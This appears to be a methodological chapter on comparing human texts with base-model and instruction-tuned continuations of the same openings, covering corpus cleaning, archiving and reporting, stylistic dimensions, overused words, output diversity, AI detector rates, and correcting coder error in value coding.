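Base models mainly fail by looping or drifting. Loops are easy to find because the same sequences of words recur far too often. In the human Czech texts, the most frequent four-word sequence occurs about 15 times per million words. Gemini 2.0 Flash, an instruction-tuned model from Google, wrote the Czech for "and that is the" 1,921 times per million, so instruction-tuned models can loop too. Another Gemini model repeated "against" so many times in a single text that a string of these words became one of the ten most frequent sequences in AI Koditex, a corpus of almost 19,000 texts. A researcher should therefore count how many texts contain a feature as well as how often it occurs.

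Drift, a gradual change in a continuation's topic, genre or language, is harder to detect because human texts also move on from their openings. A researcher can measure how similar the last few paragraphs are to the opening, take the same measurement for the human texts, and treat only the drift beyond the human level as evidence of failure.

Instruction-tuned models more often add a preface, refuse, or write something safer than the opening calls for. Prefaces have standard wordings and refusals are often short, which helps in detecting them automatically, but the labels need checking. Apart from the texts written with ChatGPT's own system prompt, the Llama base model has the highest refusal rate in AI Brown, at 1.6 percent, or eight texts. These may be failed continuations that resemble refusals, or they may reflect assistant-like text in the training data. Reading them would probably show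 which explanation is right.

A safer story is easy to miss because it is fluent, has the right length and contains no apology from the model. If a violent scene in a crime novel continues with the attacker apologising and calling an ambulance, a style measure may show nothing unusual. To find such cases, someone has to read a sample of continuations alongside their openings, concentrating on texts about sex, violence, crime or hatred.

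Length differs greatly between models, even with the same instruction. At temperature 1, GPT-4 wrote an average of about 630 words per opening, and Gemini 2.0 Flash about 2,400. The remainder of the human text is roughly 1,500 words. The base version of Llama 3.1 wrote about 900 words and the instruction-tuned version about 1,660.

These differences can produce a false result in a study of values. Suppose that both Llama models endorse tradition at the same rate, with a 2 percent chance in every 100 words. The share of texts with at least one endorsement would be

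$$1 - 0.98^{9} \approx 17\% \qquad \text{and} \qquad 1 - 0.98^{16.6} \approx 28\%$$

and a researcher who counted texts would conclude that post-training had made the model more traditional. One solution is to code only the first 600 words of every text, including the human ones. Texts that end sooner would still need separate treatment, for instance a rate per 100 words.

Anand and colleagues kept only continuations of about the same length as the human original. This filter preserves more of each text, but it also affects which texts remain in the corpus. If a base model's incoherent texts tend to be short, the filter removes many of its worst ones.

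In Czech, neither version of Llama 3.1 produced usable continuations. Without that matched pair, the corpora cannot show whether post-training has the same effect in Czech as in English. The davinci-002 model looped at temperature 0, and at temperature 1 its text was often incoherent and sometimes ungrammatical, in a way that reminded the researchers of nonsense poetry. They kept these texts as a historical artefact and put output they considered unusable in a separate folder that others can download. A researcher planning a new Czech study could first test a newer base model on 20 or 30 openings. Qwen claims that Qwen3.5 supports 201 languages and dialects, but this broad claim does not establish that it can continue a Czech novel for a thousand words.

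### What each cleaning rule removes

Every cleaning rule suits some research questions and harms others.

| Rule | Suitable for studying | Harmful for studying |
|---|---|---|
| Remove prefaces | Vocabulary and style of the continuations | How an assistant addresses its user |
| Remove refusals | How well an assistant imitates when it complies | What an assistant will not write, and why |
| Remove safer stories | Imitation of texts the assistant is willing to continue | How post-training changes content |
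| Remove loops and incoherent text | Values in readable text | How well a base model has learned to write |
| Keep only texts of similar length | Features counted per text | How much a model writes when left alone |
| Standardise line breaks and formatting | Word use | Formatting habits |

Milička and colleagues removed prefaces and refusals from the cleaned version of their corpora, then left out any text that had become too short. They kept formatting oddities, such as the extra blank lines that GPT-3.5-turbo produced at temperature 1. They also kept the safer stories, because these show the effects of post-training. For a study of values, it is inconsistent to remove refusals but keep safer stories. A model that refuses to continue a racist speech and one that turns it into a plea for tolerance may both be avoiding the same content, but only the second model's text stays in the cleaned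 corpus.

Removing refusals can completely hide a difference between the corpora. Suppose that 100 of 500 human texts argue for strict traditional morality and another 40 endorse tradition in some way, so 28 percent of the human texts endorse tradition. An assistant refuses to continue 30 of the strict texts and 5 texts that don't endorse tradition. It imitates the rest perfectly, so its share is 110 out of 500, or 22 percent. If the researcher deletes the 35 refusals and, to keep the corpora matched, the 35 corresponding human texts, both shares become 110 out of 465, or about 24 percent, and the assistant would appear to express traditional values as often as people do.

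Removing incoherent text makes the base model look better in a similar way. If 100 of its 500 continuations are unreadable and 120 of the other 400 endorse tradition, the share is 30 percent of the readable texts but only 24 percent of everything the model wrote. The 30 percent figure is better for describing the values in its readable prose, and the 24 percent figure for measuring how much usable traditional prose it produces. A study that gives only the 30 percent figure should also report that a fifth of the output was unreadable. If the failures are more common in some genres, the readable texts will also contain a different mix of genres from the human corpus.

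A filter should also run on the human texts. Song lyrics, legal documents and lists of results contain legitimate repetition, and a rule that removes many of them will also remove good imitations. It is safest to label texts, for example as "refusal", "loop" or "too short", instead of deleting them. Each analysis can then include the categories it needs, and readers can see whether the conclusion depends on which ones were included.

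### What to archive and report

The first thing to save is each model's complete response, before any cleaning. Milička and colleagues provide theirs alongside plain, cleaned and grammatically annotated versions of the text, and have published the scripts that generated them. For some older OpenAI models, the saved responses include alternative tokens and their probabilities. Later researchers can use these to examine how certain the model's predictions were, which they cannot do from the text alone.

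Saving the output of commercial models is essential because the models can be withdrawn. OpenAI released GPT-4.5 as a preview in February 2025 and shut it down on 14 July, about seven weeks after the researchers generated their English texts from it on 23 May. OpenAI now gives at least six months' notice for most models, but says it may withdraw previews after as little as two weeks. According to a later edition of its list, OpenAI will withdraw the remaining versions of GPT-4o on 14 January 2027. After that, probably none of the OpenAI models in AI Brown will be available through ordinary access.

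The date of generation matters even when a model is still available. In AI Koditex, GPT-4o wrote about 830 Czech words per opening at temperature 1 and 1,430 at temperature 0. This difference may be due to a new version of GPT-4o rather than to temperature, because the researchers generated the texts at temperature 1 in July 2024 and those at temperature 0 in May 2025, and OpenAI revised the model frequently. In English, where they generated both sets on the same day, the lengths were almost equal, at about 1,200 and 1,160 words. Readers can notice this problem only because the corpus records the dates.

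A report should give the exact name and version of each model, the provider, the date of generation and the full prompt, including any chat template. It should also give the temperature, top-p, output limit and random seed, a number that fixes the sequence of random choices. Milička and colleagues used the seed 42 for all OpenAI models, but other companies offered nothing comparable. For downloaded models, the report should also give the numerical precision, because rounding can change which token the model chooses.

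The researcher should also report, for every model and genre, how many openings she used, how many continuations she generated, and how many she removed under each rule. If she generated several candidates and kept the best, she should say how many there were and who or what chose among them.

Copyright may prevent a researcher from publishing the human texts. Milička and colleagues, for example, could freely share only the machine-generated texts, because BE21 and Koditex can be searched online but not downloaded. A researcher in this position can publish an identifier for each human text, the exact place where she cut it, and the codes for the held-back part, so that anyone with access to the original corpus can rebuild the comparison.

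## Measuring style and diversity in matched corpora

A researcher comparing human texts with machine continuations of the same openings has to decide which features to count. Style covers hundreds of features, from the share of passive verbs to average word length, and a model can match people on one and differ greatly on another. Long lists of separate counts are also hard to interpret. If a continuation has 50 percent more second-person pronouns and slightly shorter words than the original, a reader can't easily tell how its style differs overall.

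### Biber's dimensions

In 1988 the linguist Douglas Biber proposed grouping the features that tend to occur together. Stories, for example, contain many past-tense verbs and third-person pronouns, while contracts contain few of either, so both features can count towards a single scale of how narrative a text is. Biber measured 67 features in English texts and used factor analysis, a statistical method that finds groups of correlated variables, to obtain six such scales, which he called dimensions.

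To score a new text on a dimension, a program counts each relevant feature and converts the count into $z_f$, the number of standard deviations above or below the average of Biber's texts. It then adds the features on the positive side and subtracts those on the negative side:

$$D = \sum_{f \in F^+} z_f - \sum_{f \in F^-} z_f$$

Second-person pronouns and verbs such as "believe" raise a text's score on the first dimension, and long words lower it. If a text's rate of second-person pronouns is 1 standard deviation above average, its rate of such verbs is 0.5 above and its word length is 0.5 below, these three features add 1 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 2 points to its score.

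Milička and colleagues scored the English texts of their AI Brown corpus in this way. The last column of the table shows the direction in which most models differed from the human originals.

| Dimension | High score | Low score | Usual shift in machine text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Involved, like conversation | Dense with information | Towards information |
| 2 | Narrative | Not narrative | Small |
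| 3 | Reference depends on the situation ("over there") | Explicit reference ("in the kitchen drawer") | Towards explicit reference, often strongly |
| 4 | Openly persuasive | Neutral | No common direction reported |
| 5 | Abstract | Not abstract | Towards less abstract |
| 6 | Elaborated on the spot, like speech | Tightly integrated | Small |

### The stylistic benchmark

Human texts also change in style as they go on, so some difference between a continuation and the original is normal. Milička and colleagues use the two parts of each human text, the opening and the held-back remainder, to decide how much. For each dimension $d$, they subtract the model's score from the score of the human remainder and average over all texts. They divide this average shift by the standard error of the difference between the two human parts:

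$$b_d = \frac{\text{average of } (v_{\text{remainder}} - v_{\text{model}})}{\mathrm{SE}(v_{\text{remainder}} - v_{\text{opening}})}$$

The overall score of a model is the length of the vector of these values:

$$B = \sqrt{\sum_d b_d^2}$$

A model with shifts of 3, 0, 12, 4, 0 and 0 on the six dimensions would have a $B$ of 13. Nearly all of that comes from the third dimension. A model with its largest shift on another dimension could have the same $B$ but quite a different style.

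The Llama 3.1 405B base model came closest to the human texts in English. Its overall shift from them was about as large as the shift between the openings and remainders of the human texts. The remainders scored 1.5 points lower than the openings on the first dimension, which is a noticeable difference.

Where the instruction-tuned version failed, its scores clustered around −30 on the first dimension and 7.5 on the fourth, which indicates very dense and rather persuasive prose. A change of style alone would probably not give continuations of different texts almost the same score, but a loop or a stock response could, and reading the texts would show whether that happened. The model's average therefore mixes complete failures with ordinary shifts in style, and reporting the two separately would be more informative.

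Davinci-002, the oldest base model in the corpus, did very well on the third dimension, where most other models failed. Milička and colleagues think this is probably because it had neither instruction tuning nor training on the output of earlier models. The Llama result makes the second reason less convincing. The Llama base model's training data may well include machine text, yet the model must also have stayed fairly close to the human texts on the third dimension, because $B$ can never be smaller than the largest shift on a single dimension.

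Because the benchmark uses average shifts, it can miss a loss of variety. Suppose half the human texts score 10 on the first dimension and half score −10, while every model text scores 0. The average shift is zero, so the model gets a perfect score. To catch such cases, the researchers also plot every text separately. In a plot of GPT-3.5-turbo's completion and chat modes on the first two dimensions, the modes differ mainly in fiction, including humour, mystery and romance, and hardly at all in press and academic texts.

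The researchers found no systematic effect of temperature on style, though individual models can be sensitive to it. GPT-3.5-turbo in completion mode did very well at temperature 1 and came second to last at temperature 0.

The Czech comparison used a separate model with 137 features and eight dimensions. No generator came close to the human texts, and some shifted significantly on all eight dimensions. The best was Claude 3 Opus at temperature 1, with a $B$ of almost 40. Even the worst models in English barely exceeded that value. Most models wrote Czech that was more cohesive, more general and more factual than the originals, with fewer forms that address the reader.

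Part of the gap between the languages comes from the measure. A standard error shrinks as the number of texts grows, and $B$ grows with the number of dimensions. The Czech corpus has 676 texts instead of 500 and eight dimensions instead of six, so shifts of the same relative size would produce a $B$ that is larger by a factor of

$$\sqrt{\frac{676}{500} \times \frac{8}{6}} \approx 1.34$$

Claude's score would correspond to about 30 on the English scale. That is still far from the human level, so the conclusion that models imitate Czech less well holds.

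### Grammar in matched pairs of Llama 3

In *Do LLMs write like humans?*, Reinhart, Markey and colleagues (2024) analysed almost the same features, but individually. They collected 12,000 English texts, including academic articles, news, fiction, podcast transcripts and film scripts. They gave each model about 500 words of each text, asked for another 500 in the same style, and compared this with the next 500 words of the original. Four of the six models were the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3 at 8 and 70 billion parameters. The other two were GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini, whose base versions are not public.

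The instruction-tuned models used present participial clauses two to five times as often as people did. This sentence by GPT-4o contains two: "Bryan, leaning on his agility, dances around the ring, evading Show's heavy blows." These models also used 1.5 to 2 times as many nominalisations, which are nouns such as "development" made from verbs or adjectives. GPT-4o used passives without an agent about half as often as people did. In each case, the Llama base models came closer to the human rate.

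Some features do not follow this pattern. All four Llama models joined clauses with words like "and" more often than people did, while both GPT-4o models did so less often. Since the Llama base models already did this, post-training can't be the only cause. Model size made little difference, and the 70-billion-parameter models were no closer to human style than the 8-billion-parameter ones.

The researchers then trained a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, to tell people and the six models apart. It identified the right source for 66 percent of the texts, compared with 14 percent for random guessing, and when it was wrong, it had usually confused two sizes of the same model. It labelled only 4.2 percent of the machine texts as human.

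Base-model text was harder to recognise, but still clearly distinguishable from human text. Random forests typically got 93 to 98 percent right when separating human text from one model's text. A simpler classifier, which adds up the features without considering how they combine, did about as well for the instruction-tuned models but reached only about 75 percent for the Llama base models. The base models apparently use many features about as often as people do but combine them differently. Comparing only the average of each feature would therefore make their text look more human than it is.

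Classifiers trained on base-model text also failed on new material. They did no better than chance at distinguishing scientific abstracts written by people from those written by GPT-3.5, while classifiers trained on instruction-tuned text did better than chance. This suggests that instruction-tuned models from different developers share some traits.

Reinhart and colleagues dropped a text if any of the six models refused to continue it or wrote too little, so these results cover only 8,290 of the 12,000 texts. If the models failed more often on violent fiction or rough dialogue, the remaining texts are probably more conventional than the original collection.

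### Overused words and phrases

Many readers recognise machine text by its vocabulary. Reinhart and colleagues found that GPT-4o used "camaraderie" 162 times as often as people and "tapestry" 155 times as often. "Tapestry" appeared in 23 percent of GPT-4o's texts, which were about 500 words each. That is at least 460 occurrences per million words, which implies that people used the word about three times per million, or slightly more. The researchers note that these words are unremarkable in fiction but very conspicuous in a news report or an academic article.

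The instruction-tuned Llama models also overused "camaraderie" and "palpable", though less than GPT-4o did. The words the base models overused were mostly names and other words tied to a topic. The 8-billion-parameter base model used "Deborah" 52 times as often as people did, largely because it repeated the name 308 times in one text.

Measuring how often a phrase occurs takes even more text than measuring a single word. Suppose people write "a testament to" twice and an assistant writes it 100 times per million words. In a matched corpus with 750,000 human words, about the size of the human part of AI Brown, a researcher should expect 1.5 human uses and 75 by the assistant. She has a 22 percent chance of finding no human uses, in which case she cannot calculate a ratio. She would do better to take the human rate from a much larger corpus of the same genres.

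Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, investigated where such habits come from. They gave the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.2-3B the first halves of 9,853 abstracts from 2020 in PubMed, a database of medical research. The base version used "underscore" 4.3 times per million words and "nuanced" 0.6 times, while the instruction-tuned version used them 124.9 and 51.4 times. The instruction-tuned version used 814 words significantly more often than the base version did, and 813 of those significantly more often than the human authors did.

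The direction of these changes is more reliable than their size. "Nuanced" had the largest increase, at 8,343 percent, but the base model's rate of 0.6 per million amounts to only one or two occurrences in 2.3 million words. One more use by the base model could have cut the increase roughly in half. Low counts also explain why the list of top words includes "radar" and "theanine", a substance in tea, since a few abstracts on the right topic are enough to put a word on the list.

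Juzek and Ward also tested whether the people who rate answers during post-training could be the cause of the overuse of certain words. They had Llama write many versions of the same abstracts and chose 30 pairs in which one version contained far more of the overused words. They left out the best-known examples, such as "delve", because readers might already have come to dislike them. Most of the 400 participants came from African countries, since technology companies often recruit raters in the Global South. After exclusions, participants preferred the version with more of these words in 52.4 percent of 4,039 choices.

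Optimisation can magnify this tiny preference. Under the Bradley-Terry model from the first section, 52.4 percent corresponds to a reward gap of 0.096. In the ideal reweighting formula, that gap multiplies the odds of the preferred version by 2.6 if $\beta$ is 0.1, and by about 120 if $\beta$ is 0.02. A developer who sets a low penalty could therefore give a model a striking habit based on a preference that no single rater would notice.

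The evidence has two weak points. The main statistical test treats the 4,039 choices as independent, although they concern only 30 pairs of abstracts. The final Llama model also differs from the base model by both supervised fine-tuning and preference optimisation. Juzek and Ward regard preference optimisation as the most plausible cause because nobody has linked the other steps to word overuse. Testing this would require counting the same words in a model family with public intermediate versions, such as Olmo 3.

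### Shared phrases and AI detectors

The overlap measure of Anand and colleagues does not depend on words chosen in advance. At each word, they looked for the longest passage beginning there that also occurs in their reference collection of about 600 billion tokens. The average length of these passages is the overlap density:

$$\rho = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell_i$$

where $N$ is the number of words and $\ell_i$ is the length of the passage that starts at word $i$.

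| Genre | Human | Base | Instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific abstracts | 12.22 | 8.82 | 6.25 |
| Fiction | 10.27 | 6.76 | 5.16 |
| Opinion pieces | 6.11 | 5.11 | 4.78 |
| College essays | 10.73 | 5.70 | 4.87 |
| News articles | 11.74 | 7.78 | 5.34 |

In every genre, the gap between human text and base model text is larger than the gap between base and instruction-tuned model text. For college essays, the first gap is about 5 words and the second is less than 1. On this measure, most of the difference from human text exists before post-training.

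One reason may be that the collection includes the sources of some human texts, such as the website that published the essays and the Reddit threads that contain the stories. A human text may therefore match a copy of itself. The comparison between the base and instruction-tuned models avoids this problem, so it is better evidence of what post-training changes.

The detectors' results were very different, with nearly all of the difference appearing after post-training. GPTZero flagged 2.9 percent of the base continuations and 84.5 percent of the instruction-tuned ones. Pangram, the most accurate detector tested, showed a similar gap, flagging 9.2 and 98.5 percent. All but one detector flagged instruction-tuned text more often than base text, and the exception also wrongly flagged many human texts.

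A low detection rate doesn't prove that base-model text is human-like. Developers presumably train detectors mostly on assistant output, so the detectors may not have learned to recognise base-model text. Reinhart and colleagues did train random forests on base-model text, and these usually recognised it. Anand and colleagues had also screened the base continuations for broken text, so the low rates apply to the more coherent part of those models' output.

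The two kinds of model had received different prompts, which could have caused part of the gap, so Anand and colleagues gave three matched pairs the same raw text. The instruction-tuned versions still had higher detection rates, by 51 percentage points for Llama 3.1 8B, 31 for Qwen2.5 7B and 90 for Gemma 2 9B. The prompt accounts for some of the difference, but post-training has a large effect of its own.

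### Diversity at each stage of post-training

A model can write convincing text and still write much the same thing each time. *Mind the Gap* (Peeperkorn, Kouwenhoven and colleagues, 2025) examined this with 53 story ideas from a Reddit forum, each with 50 stories by people. Five base models and their instruction-tuned versions wrote 50 stories per idea, using the first 20 tokens of the human stories as openings.

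One of the measures they used was the Vendi Score. It starts from a table $K$ of the similarities between all pairs of $N$ texts, where 1 means identical. If $\lambda_1, \ldots, \lambda_N$ are the eigenvalues of $K/N$, the score is

$$\mathrm{VS} = \exp\left(-\sum_{i=1}^{N} \lambda_i \log \lambda_i\right)$$

which can be read as the effective number of different texts. Fifty identical stories score 1, and fifty with nothing in common score 50. If 40 stories were copies of one text and 10 were copies of another, completely different one, the score would be about 1.65, because the second story is relatively rare.

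Diversity in both wording and meaning was significantly lower after post-training for every model. Peeperkorn and colleagues also measured precision, the share of machine stories that resemble some human story, and recall, the share of human stories that resemble some machine story. Post-training raised precision and lowered recall, meaning that the instruction-tuned models wrote plausible stories more reliably but covered less of what people wrote. Researchers who checked only whether machine texts look human would record this as an improvement.

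For two generations of OLMo, the researchers could test the model after each stage of post-training. Supervised fine-tuning and DPO both reduced diversity, and DPO had a much stronger effect on recall. The final stage, reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers, changed little.

This ranking does not hold for Olmo 3, the next generation, in which Karouzos and colleagues found that supervised fine-tuning reduced diversity more than DPO did. The two studies used different tasks and measures, and the training data had changed. It is therefore unsafe to attribute a model's loss of diversity to either stage without testing the stages of that model.

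### Counting only usable texts

A base model can also score high on diversity because it fails in many different ways. In *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025) found that preference-tuned models produce more distinct outputs than other models when only outputs above a quality threshold are counted.

An invented example shows how this can fit with the other findings. Suppose a base model and an instruction-tuned model each write 100 stories. Only 30 of the base model's stories are readable, and 27 of those are clearly different from one another. The instruction-tuned model writes 90 readable stories, of which 45 are clearly different. The base model's readable stories are more varied, since 90 percent of them are different compared with 50 percent, but the instruction-tuned model produces more different readable stories from 100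 attempts.

The first figure is usually more relevant for a comparison with a human corpus, because nearly all human texts are readable and the question is how much they vary. After filtering, the researcher should compare samples of equal size, since a larger sample nearly always contains more distinct texts.

### Older base models and newer assistants

*More Aligned, Less Diverse?* (Gude, Santos-Ríos and colleagues, 2026) compares first paragraphs of *New York Times* articles with versions written by base models from 2023 (early versions of Llama, Falcon and Mistral) and by newer instruction-tuned models, including GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Qwen 2.5. Each model received the article's headline and first three words.

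The researchers analysed the sentences with a detailed computer grammar of English and measured how evenly each group used its grammatical constructions. Journalists used the widest range, and the newer models used a narrower range than the older ones. But the older base models were more diverse than the journalists in their lexical types, which describe how a word behaves grammatically, for instance as a verb that takes an object. Because a model can be more diverse than human writers as well as less, a study should measure the distance from the human level in either direction.

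The two groups of models differ in age, training data, prompt and often size, and any of these could have contributed to the result. The older models completed a text, while the newer ones were instructed to act as a professional journalist and write one paragraph of several sentences, without a title or bullet points. Sentences of up to 15 tokens made up 35 to 39 percent of the older models' output and 1 to 4 percent of the newer models', compared with about a third for the journalists. The request for a well-formed paragraph could have caused part of that drop even if post-training had no effect on sentence length. Including the base version of Mistral 7B v0.3 would have given the researchers at least one matched pair.

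In the same study, GPT-4o used very few em dashes or semicolons, although both are common in journalism. This provides evidence against the popular view of em dashes as a sign of AI writing. Post-training did not add em dashes in the small comparison of Llama versions in *The Last Fingerprint* either. Em dashes may be typical of some assistants, but these results give no reason to expect post-training in general to add them.

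### When longer answers look like imitation

People in conversation tend to repeat each other's grammar. In *Instruction-Tuned Models Locally Produce More Syntactic Overlap*, Eberstadt (2026) tested whether language models do the same, using eight matched pairs of Llama and Gemma models. The models replaced one speaker in 707 written dialogues. Eberstadt then counted how many grammatical rules from the other person's last turn recurred in the reply, such as the rule that a noun phrase can consist of an article and a noun.

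In all eight pairs, the instruction-tuned version reused more rules than the base version, and every instruction-tuned model reused more than the person it replaced. Eberstadt also compared the same replies with a random turn from a different dialogue, and the instruction-tuned models overlapped more with that too. Much of the overlap therefore had nothing to do with the conversation, so the higher reuse does not by itself show that post-training teaches models to mimic their users.

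The number of different rules in each reply explains much of this. Suppose a base model's reply contains 5 rules, 2 of them from the previous turn, and an instruction-tuned model's reply contains 12, 3 of them from the previous turn. The second reply reuses more rules, but they make up a smaller share of its total, 25 percent instead of 40. When Eberstadt held the number of rules constant, the result reversed, and the odds that an instruction-tuned model would reuse a given rule were about 40 percent lower than for its base version.

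Both results are valid. The uncorrected figure describes what users experience, since they read the reply with all its overlap. The corrected figure is closer to a tendency to imitate, but Eberstadt treats it as descriptive because the model itself determines how many rules its reply contains. Researchers who report only one figure could reach opposite conclusions about post-training from the same texts, depending on which one they choose.

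## Coding values in human, base-model and instruction-tuned text

Value coding means labelling passages for the values they express. A program can count passives and em dashes, but deciding whether a passage endorses tradition takes judgement. The coder can be a person or a language model, and the labels can come from a fixed list or from the texts themselves. A poor choice of coder or labels can produce a false difference between human and machine text or hide a real one.

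### Fixed lists and categories drawn from the texts

Schwartz's ten basic values are a widely used fixed list. Benevolence is concern for people close to us, and universalism is concern for all people and for nature. Tradition is respect for inherited customs, conformity is restraint under social norms, and security is safety and stability. Power is status and control, and achievement is success through competence. Self-direction is independent thought and action, stimulation is novelty and excitement, and hedonism is pleasure. *More Context, Larger Models, or Moral Knowledge?* (2026) uses a refined version with 19 values and treats each as a separate yes-or-no question, so one text can be labelled with several.

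With a fixed list of values, coders can apply the same labels to every source, but people often disagree about which label fits. In *Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?* (Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues, 2026), two people chose the main value in each of 1,000 short Russian texts and agreed on 62.4 percent of them. Across 20 language models, the coding was correct for 82 percent of the benevolence texts but only 61 percent of the tradition texts, which the models often labelled as conformity. Ordinary prose is probably harder to code, because the study used texts that two other models had labelled identically.

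A fixed list of values can also favour one source of text by leaving out values that another expresses. Huang and colleagues found that practical and knowledge-related values made up more than half of all value mentions in Claude's answers. Schwartz's list has no obvious label for thoroughness or logical coherence, so a coder would have to ignore these values or force them into achievement, while newspaper columns about family, faith and safety would fit the list well.

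Categories drawn from the texts being studied avoid this problem but favour whichever texts they came from. Suppose a researcher reads 200 assistant answers about family holidays and derives the categories "open communication", "healthy boundaries" and "respect for different views". Columns written by people on the same subject may appeal to duty towards the dead or to not making a fuss. Coded with the assistant's categories, these columns would seem to express few values. *MoVa* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2025), a collection of datasets and methods for value coding, leaves out frameworks derived from machine text for a similar reason. A researcher building categories should take equal numbers of passages from the human, base-model and instruction-tuned corpora, hide their sources, and then apply the finished list to new passages.

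The rule for what counts as expressing a value also has to be the same for every source. Huang and colleagues counted implied values only for the assistant, so their figures for the assistant and its users are not comparable. *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* (2025) uses a coding prompt that covers both stated and implied values. Each text receives one of five grades, from "strongly opposes" to "strongly aligns", so a text that praises obedience is graded differently from one that condemns it.

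### Human and machine morals for the same stories

Wu and Piper (2026), in *Lessons Without Borders?*, compared the lessons that people and models draw from stories. They took plot summaries of 14 novels from 14 countries and machine-translated each into the other 13 languages. For each story in each language, three people each wrote a moral, for a total of 588. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash each wrote 196, with instructions to answer as a native speaker from the country in question.

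The researchers then had both models code every moral with the prompt from *MoVa*, which asks whether a text "involves" each of the ten values. With GPT-4o as the coder, 35.9 percent of the human morals expressed none of the ten, compared with 2.6 percent of the models' morals. With Gemini as the coder, the figures were 4.8 and 0.1 percent. (The last figure must be a mistake or refer to a different total, since 0.1 percent of the models' 392 morals is less than one moral.)

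The table shows the percentage of morals that expressed some of the values, according to each coder.

| Value | GPT-4o coding: human | GPT-4o | Gemini | Gemini coding: human | GPT-4o | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security | 17.3 | 44.9 | 24.0 | 65.1 | 73.0 | 70.4 |
| Self-direction | 16.2 | 42.9 | 33.2 | 42.0 | 64.8 | 61.7 |
| Benevolence | 12.9 | 33.2 | 26.5 | 29.3 | 41.3 | 38.8 |
| Achievement | 3.6 | 2.0 | 4.1 | 14.3 | 17.3 | 17.3 |
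| Tradition | 1.2 | 1.0 | 3.1 | 11.1 | 3.1 | 7.7 |
| Power | 2.7 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 7.3 | 2.0 | 3.1 |

The two coders agreed on 85.3 percent of the labels. Gemini gave labels more than twice as often as GPT-4o, a difference so large that nearly all the disagreements must be labels that only Gemini gave. The choice of coder even affects which source looks more traditional. GPT-4o found tradition more often in the morals Gemini wrote than in the human ones, while Gemini found it less often. GPT-4o's comparison involves only six and seven morals, so the difference could easily be chance.

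The gap may exist because the models' morals contain more values or because the values in them are more explicit. Wu and Piper lean towards the second explanation. For one crime story, GPT-4o's Korean moral was "Justice ultimately prevails, and wrongdoing will inevitably pay the corresponding price." A Korean participant wrote "Sometimes not knowing is a remedy." The human moral may well express a value, such as security or benevolence, but the coder has to work out which.

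Gemini's results give some support to the idea that human and model morals differ in how explicitly they state values. If many human morals imply values without stating them, a more generous coder should find those values and the gap should shrink. It did, from 33 points to less than 5. But Gemini found a value in almost everything, which leaves little room for any gap. A better test would be to have people label stated and implied values separately. If the models' morals had more stated values but the totals were similar, explicitness would explain the difference.

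The researchers also discarded and replaced about 12 percent of the original human morals because they resembled the models' answers. This was a reasonable precaution against participants who used AI, but it could also remove conventional morals that people had written themselves. Even if every discarded moral had expressed a value and no replacement had, the human figure under GPT-4o would have risen only from about 24 to 35.9 percent, so the filter cannot explain the gap under GPT-4o, though it could explain the whole gap under Gemini.

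Wu and Piper conclude that models over-represent common values and under-represent rarer ones such as power, achievement and hedonism. For achievement, this doesn't hold when Gemini is the coder. The concentration of labels supports their broader point more firmly. When GPT-4o was the coder, security, self-direction, benevolence and universalism made up 73 percent of the labels on human morals and 86 percent of those on GPT-4o's morals. When Gemini was the coder, the shares were 67 and 75 percent.

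The study did not test a base model, so it cannot show whether post-training caused any of these differences. A base model might produce oblique morals like the Korean participant's, or it might already produce mostly proverb-like ones.

### Correcting for coder errors

A coder that recognises stated values better than implied ones can produce a gap on its own. Suppose that a value is present in 40 percent of the human passages and 40 percent of the instruction-tuned passages. The coder's specificity, the share of passages without the value that it correctly leaves unlabelled, is 95 percent on both. Its sensitivity, the share of passages with the value that it finds, is 70 percent on human text and 95 percent on instruction-tuned text. It will then report

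$$0.40 \times 0.70 + 0.60 \times 0.05 = 0.31$$

for the human passages and

$$0.40 \times 0.95 + 0.60 \times 0.05 = 0.41$$

for the instruction-tuned ones. The 10-point difference comes entirely from the coder. Yet the coder labels 90 percent of all passages correctly, so a reader who saw only its overall accuracy would have no reason to doubt the result.

If $p$ is the reported share, $Se$ the sensitivity and $Sp$ the specificity, the true share $\theta$ satisfies $p = Se\,\theta + (1 - Sp)(1 - \theta)$. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) solves this equation to get a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

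$$\theta = \frac{p + Sp - 1}{Se + Sp - 1}$$

For the human passages, this gives $0.26 / 0.65 = 0.40$, and for the instruction-tuned ones $0.36 / 0.90 = 0.40$.

The correction works only if the researcher estimates error rates separately for each source. If she used the average sensitivity of 82.5 percent for both, she would get 34 and 46 percent, and the false gap would grow from 10 points to 13. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) describes a test on exam questions in which a correction with shared error rates ranked two models in the wrong order with high confidence.

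Crayton (2026), in *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, found errors of this kind in a study of six models. The study tested whether certain follow-up prompts make models more likely to invent claims about nonexistent films, cities and scientists. The automatic scorer had a high overall F1 score of 0.92 (F1 combines the share of labels that are right with the share of cases found), but it wrongly flagged between 2.6 and 33.3 percent of the acceptable answers, depending on the prompt. For one pair of prompts, its labels showed a difference of 9.3 points, while a separate rater's labels showed a difference of 2.3 points, which could be chance. The rater was also a language model, so its labels may be wrong too.

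Value coders can be much less accurate. With the *MoVa* prompt, GPT-4o-mini had an average F1 score of 0.44 across the ten values on a set of human-written arguments from the United States. Chen and colleagues advise users to trust aggregate results more than labels for individual texts. This works when errors are random, but averaging does not remove errors that depend on the source of the text.

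Correction also makes the estimate less precise. In the invented example, suppose the machine coder labels 500 passages from each source and a person hand-codes another 200 from each to estimate the error rates. The corrected gap would be zero, with a 95 percent margin of error of about 11 points. The uncorrected gap of 10 points has a margin of 6, so it would look significant despite being wrong. The hand-coded passages alone would give a margin of about 10 points, so the machine coding would not have improved the estimate.

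In Fiedler's simulations, a different method called PPI++ held up better when the coder was poor. It starts from the hand-coded share and adjusts it:

$$\hat\theta = \bar{Y} + \lambda\,(p_{\text{new}} - p_{\text{hand}})$$

Here $\bar{Y}$ is the share a person found in the hand-coded passages, $p_{\text{hand}}$ and $p_{\text{new}}$ are the coder's shares in those passages and in the remaining ones, and $\lambda$ is a weight chosen to make the estimate as precise as possible. In the example, this would reduce the margin to about 7 points.

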